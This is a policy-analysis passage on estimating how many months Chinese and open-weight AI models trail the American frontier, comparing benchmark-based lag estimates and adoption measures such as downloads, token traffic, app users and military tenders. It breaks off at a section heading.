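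The estimated lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each test within a domain. V4 took nine tests, including three in mathematics but only one in cyber and one in abstract reasoning. The cyber test, a set of hacking exercises, therefore counts three times as much as each mathematics test. The three tests on which V4 trailed badly carry half the total weight, so an evaluator who counted all nine equally would probably have found a shorter lag. CAISI has a good reason for its rule, because without it anyone could hide a weakness by adding more mathematics tests. But someone still has to choose the domains, and an education ministry might well choose different ones from a defence ministry.

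The single ability score is a bigger simplification. The formula gives a model with a higher θ a better chance at every task, so it can't describe a model that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking. To address this for GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber, so its July report has two lags, six months overall and four in cyber.

### From a score to a date

The simplest way to turn a foreign model's ability score into months is to find the first American model that scored at least as high and count the months between the two releases. An evaluator can also draw a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the time between the lines. CAISI starts its trend lines at OpenAI's o1, because frontier models were reasoning models from that point on. Trend lines reduce the effect of chance in release dates, but they assume steady progress.

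On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model in the table to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025. Judged by these release dates, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

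On its release day, Kimi was also 6.1 points behind the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 6.1 points is a little over five months of progress and 7.8 points is almost seven. The matched lag stayed at five months because the new release didn't change the date when an American model first reached Kimi's level.

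The two ways of measuring the gap also give different averages. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Four months is how long ago closed models were at the level open-weight models have reached now. If open-weight developers improve at the average pace of 14 points a year, they will need about seven months to reach the level of today's best closed models. Both figures are valid, but the second will usually be larger just after a big American release. It is also more useful to officials who want to know how much time they have, although it is a rough forecast and less certain.

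Points from different editions of the index are also hard to compare. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but in the May 2026 table those two models are less than 3 points apart.

Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put the model more than eight months behind, while one at the top would put it almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro. This range exaggerates the uncertainty in the lag, because the intervals for its American rivals stretch upwards in much the same way, which suggests that the models share most of the error. Still, a lag of "four months" is better read as "a few months". CAISI's margins look much tighter, at 28 points either way for V4. If V4 was level with GPT-5, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5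 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. Sampling error is therefore a minor reason for the disagreement between evaluators.

### The published estimates

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum gap of four months and a maximum of 14. The data run to December 2025.

The British government's main contribution is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security background, and eight call for a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Judging by their results, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier at every level of difficulty,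 and V4 Pro was five months behind.

UK AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading cyber model even when it was new. The institute treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the 70 tasks, because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. From both kinds of test, it estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

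The tests gave all the models the same token limits, but token prices differ between models. At advertised prices, a full run against the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help little if V4 Pro always stalls at the same step, but on tasks it solves occasionally, the lag at equal cost would be shorter than the lag UK AISI measured.

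Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, worked with colleagues to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Their paper, *How Far Behind Are Open Models* (2026), sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5 percent of the score, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. From about 110 such measurements on 17 benchmarks, the paper found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

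Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis think it's a mistake to use one set of tests for all years, because each benchmark distinguishes between the models of its own time and then stops being useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

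Others use the index published by Artificial Analysis, the private testing firm. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the record-setting open-weight models on that index, put the lag at 3.4 months in June 2026. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The remaining figures in the table come from *Open-weight models*, a dated list of Epoch AI's findings.

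| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 3 |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general index | 7 (range 4–14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five domains | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January, general index | 4 |
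| 2026 | Ihle and colleagues | Open-weight and closed models, 17 benchmarks | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Open-weight and closed models, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4–7 |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match the first closed models of the agent era | 4.8 and 6 |
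| September 2026 | Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | 4 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber index | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Open-weight and closed models, Artificial Analysis scores | about 3 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests is probably the biggest reason these estimates differ. On the Artificial Analysis index, V4 Pro matched Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* lists this as the smallest gap on record. CAISI put the same model eight months behind, using a set of tests in which three hard ones carried half the weight.

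Ihle and colleagues suspect that open-weight developers train more heavily on material resembling the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their data. If so, the lag in real work may be even longer than on private tests. But some errors can make the lag look longer than it is. People who run private tests often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI also had access to one of the private mathematics tests, and the makers of closed models may have seen some of the ARC puzzles while their models were taking the test. CAISI ran V4 on its own servers and still found a lag of eight months, so poor hosting can't explain the whole lag.

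It is also hard to tell whether the longer lag on private tests comes from their secrecy or their subject matter. All three benchmarks that Ihle and colleagues class as "reasoning" are private, so the lag may partly reflect what those tests ask. GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by about as much as V4's between the public SWE-Bench Verified and the private PortBench, which also suggests that the kind of task matters. This uncertainty may not matter much to an official, because whether the cause is secrecy or difficulty, the longer lags appear on tests that are harder to prepare for, as most real work is.

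Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons overlap but differ because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and American companies publish some open weights. The difference is small for recent years because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. When Ihle and colleagues repeated their analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the results were basically the same back to July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before then, the Chinese-only lag was notably longer. This helps explain why Epoch's average for China since 2023 is seven months, while its figures for recent open-weight models are three and four months.

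The distinction does matter for a procurement ban. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier, and the best Chinese one three months behind. By that estimate, a company that had to give up Chinese models but still wanted to run one on its own machines would lose about three months of progress. The loss on its own tasks could be larger or smaller.

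The sources disagree on whether the lag is growing. UK AISI found that it had narrowed in cyber. Ihle and colleagues found that it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Cloutier and colleagues found that the catch-up time halves with each era and called the pattern "remarkably consistent". Their evidence is rather thin, since three eras give only two changes to compare. Matching took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era, which is close to a halving, but only if the agent era starts with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, and counting from its release gives six months, a fall of less than a third.

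One release can shift these trends considerably. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A month later, R1 was about four months behind o1-preview by the stopwatch method. The gap looked smaller because V3 was an older kind of model that DeepSeek released late, while R1 was an early copy of a new idea. Chinese engineers had not made up six months in four weeks. A ministry that briefed its minister in both months would have reported that the American lead had collapsed, when the more durable lesson was that new methods spread quickly.

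### Percentage gaps

Some analysts report a percentage instead of a number of months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the US and China at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily was reporting about 3 percent.

A percentage gap on a fixed set of tests shrinks as both sides approach full marks, even if the weaker side stays just as far behind in ability. In the table of chances above, the same 460-point difference in ability appears as a gap of 43 percentage points on tasks of middling difficulty and 3 on easy ones. This effect builds slowly, so it is unlikely to explain much of a fall from 9 to 6 percent in a single month. GLM-5.2 came out that June, and CAISI also found it closer to the frontier than V4 had been. The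 gap in ability probably did narrow, but nobody can tell from the percentages how much of it remained.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study from an AI safety research programme, calculated the gap between the best American and Chinese models in several ways from the same results and got answers from 1.4 to 6.8 percent. It also compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model and test. The developers' scores were 5 points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. That difference of 5 points is about as large as the gap itself, so an analyst who used developers' figures for one country and independent ones for the other could create a lead or erase one.

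### One model in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had shrunk from 6–8 months to a couple of weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

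One can get a lag that short by counting from June, when Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8, a model that K3 beat on several measures. The usual method would count from the earlier date when an American model first reached K3's level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged K3 to be at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues similarly wrote that although K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their combined measure, they still preferred Fable for their own daily work.

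Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) set that remark beside K3's release ten weeks later, as if the model had overtaken the estimate, but K3's impressive scores were mostly in areas other than cyber. In joint British and American testing published a week after the launch, K3 did not manage to run its own code on the target through any of 41 browser flaws, whereas the strongest American models did so with 20 on average. K3 reached step 17 on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the American models. NIST cautioned that K3's overall cyber rating was unusually uncertain because it rested on one benchmark, but K3 trailed in both kinds of test.

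Amodei's estimate has held up fairly well so far. In December, UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched an Anthropic model from June, which implied a lag of at most six months, around the bottom of his range.

### What a system can do, and how far behind it is

In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Daniel Remler (2026) argues that estimating how far China is behind misleads policy-makers, and that Chinese systems should be judged in absolute terms. He argues that rankings make governments complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A system that can run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat whether or not a better American system exists. He would have officials ask whether a model has crossed a specific threshold, because a threshold leads to a specific response. The report came out in June 2026, and events the following month supported his point about complacency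 and defeatism. Axios reported that American leaders and policy-makers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months until K3 came out and people began to talk of a lost lead.

The joint test of K3 produced an absolute finding. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones. NIST concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it initial access and told it to attack. The test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the finding doesn't extend to well-guarded targets. Unlike the phrase "significantly below the frontier", it still gives the owner of a small network something to act on. Epoch AI reported another absolute finding in October. GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users to write working exploits for six releases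 of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A software company can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, without knowing how old the equivalent American model is.

Absolute measures are harder to produce than Remler's argument suggests. Somebody has to set the threshold, build a realistic test for it and run the model well enough to find out whether it can pass. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, whereas in a comparison it affects both models and part of the error cancels out. Remler himself uses American models as reference points, explaining that independent tests of Chinese systems are scarce and that readers know what the American ones can do. This is a sensible shortcut, since so many people have used Opus 4.6 that it is informative to say GLM-5.2 hacks about as well.

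An estimate of the lag also gives advance warning, whereas a threshold test gives none until a model has crossed the threshold. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen. A lag of four to seven months implied that open-weight models would reach the same level between August and November. K3.1 Pro's results in December suggest that this forecast would have been roughly right, although three simulated networks are limited evidence.

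A six-month lag in an attacker's model matters to a hospital if someone used those months to fix the hospital's software. Otherwise, only the model's absolute capability matters.

Governments also need relative measures to judge their own policies. Export controls are meant to slow a rival down, so the gap between the countries is the natural measure of their effect. Remler partly agrees, treating the ability and adoption of Chinese models as a proxy for the combined effect of the controls and China's efforts to get around them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could grow to as much as nine months under pressure from chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Testing that forecast later will require the same index and matching rule at both dates, because a change of method could easily produce the extra months.

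Months are also an awkward unit when the pace of progress changes. Mowshowitz thought K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now". If the frontier moves twice as fast, a steady lag of six months means twice the difference in ability. To judge the effect of chip controls, it would be better to report both the lag in months and the gap in points.

Neither number predicts what would happen if American companies slowed down to work on safety. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese ability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If the homegrown part is large, Chinese laboratories would keep advancing during an American slowdown and could catch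 up in about as many months as they are now behind. If most of the ability is derived, their progress would slow too, and the gap might hardly change.

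## Records of use: downloads, traffic, surveys and procurement

Estimates of China's lag in AI compare models' test results and leave out how many people use each model. A weaker model can have far more users than a better one if it is free or comes with a phone. Governments that worry about dependence on foreign suppliers, or that expect AI to make a rival richer, may care more about how widely a model is used than about how well it scores on tests.

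No single organisation can count it. The developer of a closed model has logs of every request but chooses what to publish. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody else can see what they do with it. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, therefore call adoption inherently hard to measure. Analysts combine several partial measures:

| Measure | What one unit is | Who counts it | Main bias |
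|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | A request for a model's files | Hugging Face | Automated systems request the same model repeatedly |
| Derivative models | An adapted copy that somebody published | Hugging Face | Many have almost no users, and private copies are invisible |
| Token traffic | A token that a model reads or writes | OpenRouter | Covers one intermediary |
| App users | A person who opened an app that month | Market researchers | One visit counts as much as daily use |
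| Surveys | A person or firm that reports using AI | Statistical offices and pollsters | Answers depend on the wording |
| Revenue | Money from customers | The company | Free use counts as nothing |
| Procurement notices | A request to buy, or a signed contract | Government buyers | Secret purchases are missing, and the product may never work |

CAISI used the first three in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. NIST reported that DeepSeek trailed American developers in adoption but that downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. The January starting point makes the growth look more dramatic, because DeepSeek was little known abroad until it released R1 on 20 January.

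CAISI also counted queries on OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many firms' models through one account. DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model used for comparison, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Meinhardt and colleagues reprint a chart from the evaluation showing that, by February 2025, developers were uploading more models based on Chinese originals than on American ones. Models derived from Alibaba's outnumbered those derived from Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined.

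### Downloads and derivatives

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads in total, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

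Many of these requests are automated. A software team may run automatic tests every time it changes its code, and a test that loads a small model can download it again each time. One team could produce thousands of downloads without using the model for any real work. Small models are the most affected, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads. Large models are affected too. DeepSeek's R1 had 24.8 million recorded downloads by May 2026, but the full model needs a big server, so few of those requests can have come from new users setting it up.

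Download counts miss some use. A bank that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds one download. Cloud companies keep their own copies, and some users get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Lambert and Brand think the broad trends hold despite these problems, because the other measures they checked moved in the same direction.

China's share of downloads also depends on the denominator. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41 percent over the previous year, but other published figures give very different answers:

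| Source | Downloads counted | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Meinhardt and colleagues | All models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% (American: 16%) |
| Hugging Face | The year to March 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | Leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |

Some of the difference is real growth, since the periods differ. But about half of all downloads on the site are of models from developers without a clear home country, and leaving those out roughly doubles every country's share.

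In August 2026 Alibaba said that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). The article compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's total implies about 500 million downloads a month, whereas Lambert and Brand counted 154 million for Qwen in February, a month with a major release. Use may have grown a lot since then, but Alibaba may also have counted more kinds of models or more websites. Qwen is very probably in the lead, but comparing Alibaba's own total with Hugging Face's counts for its rivals doesn't reliably show by how much.

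To correct for size and age, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

relative adoption = downloads after *t* days ÷ tenth-highest count in the size class after *t* days

Qwen3.5-4B, for example, scored 4.8 because it had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with about 500,000 for the tenth-ranked model of its class at the same point. Some American models look much stronger on this measure than on raw downloads. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. China's lead in raw downloads is therefore due in large part to Qwen's small models. Like raw downloads, however, the measure can miss use that doesn't involve downloading a model. A model from the phone maker Xiaomi rose from zero to 27 percent of open-weight traffic on OpenRouter within about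 a month of its release, with no comparable rise in downloads.

Derivative models are better evidence of use than downloads, because someone had to adapt the model and publish the result. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. By August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 added daily, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba's figure that month was over 300,000. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, since in March Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives for the Qwen family but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

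Publishing a derivative takes some effort but doesn't mean anyone uses it. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and Lambert and Brand attribute a June 2024 spike in derivatives mostly to spam. Companies that adapt a model for internal use usually keep the result private.

Even so, derivative models are relevant to an argument that raw downloads can't support. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, describes a loop in which wide use of Chinese open-weight models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Alibaba can learn from a published derivative, but it gains nothing when a test server repeatedly downloads the same file.

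Engagement with a new model peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. Yet none of the 25 most downloaded models between January and August 2026 came out that year, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report. Old models probably stay at the top because so much software requests them automatically.

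### Token traffic

OpenRouter's figures are closer to actual use, since the site counts a token only when a model reads or writes it. In the week to 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens. Six of its nine busiest models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese. The ratio of nearly six to one covers only the top nine models, and almost 40 percent of the site's tokens went to others.

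OpenRouter's data describes the world market even less well. When Chinese models first moved ahead in February, the state broadcaster CGTN reported it under the headline *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026). But OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it. As Yicai Global points out, this leaves out developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps. A company that is happy with OpenAI's models can buy from OpenAI directly, so OpenRouter attracts customers who want to compare models and prices.

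OpenRouter handles only a small share of AI use, judging by official Chinese figures. China's National Data Administration reported that the country was using more than 30 trillion tokens a day by the end of June 2025, or about 210 trillion a week. OpenRouter, which has customers worldwide, handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and did not reach China's June 2025 volume until November 2026.

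OpenRouter is more useful for questions about its own customers. In July 2026, American companies on the site ran about 58 percent of their tokens through Chinese models, compared with less than 10 percent in early 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. This is good evidence that many American developers will use a Chinese model if the price is low enough. But the figure covers only traffic on OpenRouter, so it doesn't show the Chinese share of all AI use by American companies.

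Token counts can also mislead as a measure of work, because agents reread the record of what they have done at every step. In October 2026 the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). By November agents were making 21 percent of the requests but using 79 percent of the tokens. A developer who switches one badly designed agent to a cheap Chinese model can therefore change the statistics more than an office full of people who chat with an American model.

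Prices have a similar effect. The consultancy Sinolytics compared DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at $25. Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150 percent in weekly traffic to free offers from Nvidia and the Chinese internet company Tencent. Much of that traffic would presumably disappear if the companies started charging.

Ranking models by spending instead of tokens nearly reverses the order. In late November, open-weight models, many of them Chinese, handled 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of customers' spending. The average closed-model token brought in roughly ten times as much money as the average open-weight one. Customers seem to send bulk work to cheap models and keep paying for closed ones where quality matters.

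Token counts overstate the use of cheap models, but spending understates it. Between early January and late November, paid tokens on the site grew 52-fold while spending grew only 8.4-fold, because the average price per token fell by 84 percent.

### App users and the holiday giveaways

TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) reports an estimate from the market research firm QuestMobile that Chinese apps built around AI had 499 million monthly users by mid-2026, 85 percent more than a year earlier. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) gives the same firm's figure for AI features installed by phone makers, which reached 755 million people. *中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명* (김, 2026) reported in September that another tracker put the AI app market at 577 million monthly users, over half of China's mobile internet users. Someone can therefore support a larger or smaller figure by choosing which published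 estimate to cite.

User counts for a single product can also differ. QuestMobile put Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, at 382 million monthly users for the first half of 2026, with Alibaba's Qwen app at 167 million and DeepSeek at 130 million, according to *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The data firm Xsignal put Doubao at 528 million in June. Xsignal's count includes the website as well as the app, according to *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, *Beijing News*, 2026). Only ByteDance has the logs needed to check the two Doubao figures.

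Monthly figures also count people who opened an app only once, and companies can pay to attract such users. During the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, Chinese technology companies gave away cash through their AI apps. Alibaba announced a 3 billion yuan (about $410 million) giveaway for Qwen, Tencent 1 billion for its chatbot Yuanbao, and the search company Baidu 500 million, according to the Asia Society.

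Yuanbao had about 21 million weekly users at the end of 2025, according to Sun (2026). It passed 50 million daily users during the February holiday, Remler reports. By June, after two months of decline, it had fallen below 100 million monthly users in Xsignal's count. The February figure reflected Tencent's marketing spending, so it would have misled an official who took it as evidence that the company had caught up in AI. Yuanbao's earlier growth was also partly due to DeepSeek, because daily users had increased tenfold after Tencent added DeepSeek's model to the app, according to Caixin Global (2026).

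The giveaways did have a lasting effect on Qwen. Its monthly users rose from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million. After a recovery in June, July's figure was 177 million, according to 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*. Qwen therefore kept about 42 percent of the users it had gained:

share of the gain kept = (177 − 72) ÷ (322 − 72) = 42%

Some of those people would have come anyway, because the whole market was growing. Doubao's users rose by nearly 60 percent between January and June. If Qwen had grown at that rate without a giveaway, it would have reached about 115 million users, so the campaign may have left it with around 60 million extra. Sun's argument that cash could not create lasting loyalty to Yuanbao looks fairly accurate, but it seems too pessimistic if applied to Qwen.

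How often people return is a better measure than how many came. These are QuestMobile's figures for September 2026, as reported by 李 (2026), in *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一*:

| App | Uses per person per month | Minutes per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 72.0 | 132.5 |
| DeepSeek | 65.9 | 136.7 |
| Yuanbao | 38.7 | not given |
| Kimi | 26.2 | not given |
| Qwen | under 20 | not given |

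DeepSeek had fewer monthly users than Qwen, but its users opened the app more than three times as often. Multiplying these rates by the earlier user numbers gives DeepSeek about 8.6 billion uses a month and Qwen at most 3.3 billion. The two sets of figures come from different months, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Doubao's and DeepSeek's users spent about two minutes on each use, which suggests they used the apps more for quick questions than for long pieces of work.

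User numbers can also understate demand. Kimi's monthly users rose by 62 percent in July after Moonshot launched K3, but requests exceeded the company's server capacity. On 19 July, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions.

### Surveys, national statistics and revenue

Surveys can reach people missed by app trackers and website traffic data, including employees who use AI inside other software. China's main official source is the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which surveys residents about their internet use. It reported 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025, or more than a third of the population. The rise came just after R1 had made chatbots a national topic. But CNNIC counts both people who use AI every day and people who have tried it a few times, so the doubling is weak evidence of how much each person uses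 it.

Business survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Late in 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from roughly 10 to 17 percent, mostly because of the new wording. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness unless the surveys ask the same question, and "uses AI" may mean an automated factory in one survey and a clerk who drafts emails with it in another. Managers may also say yes because their government has told them to adopt AI, or no because they don't know their staff use it.

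Comparable figures for many countries mostly come from companies with a global customer base. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia. Because Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for devices the data doesn't cover, and sells competing AI services, its figures are more reliable for broad patterns than for exact shares. DeepSeek's high shares are plausible, since American developers don't offer their services in some of the countries where it did best.

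Revenue is harder to inflate than a user count because customers have to pay. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress, notes that American companies earn far more directly from their models than Chinese companies do. But revenue can understate use, since a factory may benefit from running a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers while the developer earns nothing.

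Analysts should also check what kind of revenue a company reports. "Annual recurring revenue" usually means one month's subscription revenue multiplied by twelve, a figure that can fall as fast as it rose. A cloud company may count revenue from renting out computing power as AI sales. Zhipu and MiniMax have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 and must publish audited accounts, so their figures are more reliable than those of private companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot.

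### State firms and military tenders

Within weeks of R1's release, more than 20 Chinese state firms announced that they had integrated DeepSeek's models. R1 was free and the government was promoting AI, so an announcement was easy to make and could please a firm's superiors. It shows that the firm had connected the model to some of its systems, but not whether ten people were trying it in a pilot or every engineer relied on it.

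A firm that depends on a model will renew its server contract, hire people to maintain the system and pay for an upgrade when a better model comes out. An analyst can look for evidence of this in tender databases and job advertisements a year or two after the firm announces the system. If the only public record is still the original press release, the safest assumption is that the firm tried the model and that outsiders don't know whether it kept using it.

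Public tenders are also one of the few sources of information about AI in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Researchers collect notices from the websites where military units and state defence companies advertise purchases. They search the notices for AI terms, then read the matches to remove false ones, since sellers call all sorts of equipment "intelligent". They sort the remaining notices by purpose and record the buyer, supplier and price. They also look up who owns each supplier and whether the supplier is under foreign sanctions.

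*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records published in 2020. It identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about half of one percent of the total. The military was buying AI for uses including autonomous vehicles, surveillance, maintenance, training and electronic warfare. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded since 2010, and only 8 percent appeared on American sanctions or export control lists. The study estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

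In 2025, CSET similarly analyzed 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found private companies and universities working alongside the traditional state suppliers. That October, Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 mentioned DeepSeek's models and one mentioned Alibaba's.

These studies are good evidence of what the army wants and who sells to it, but much weaker evidence of what it can do. A tender describes a product that a unit hopes to buy, and even the best bidder may not be able to build it. After the unit signs a contract, the supplier still has to deliver, the product has to pass its tests, and soldiers have to learn to use it. Those stages rarely leave public records, so a count of tenders can exaggerate the army's capability.

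Procurement records can also understate the Chinese army's use of AI, because the army doesn't advertise its most sensitive purchases. A unit that downloads DeepSeek's weights and has its own engineers set them up needs no tender. Chinese analysts who read American defence contracts face the same limits, although the Pentagon publishes more.

### How much use matters for national power

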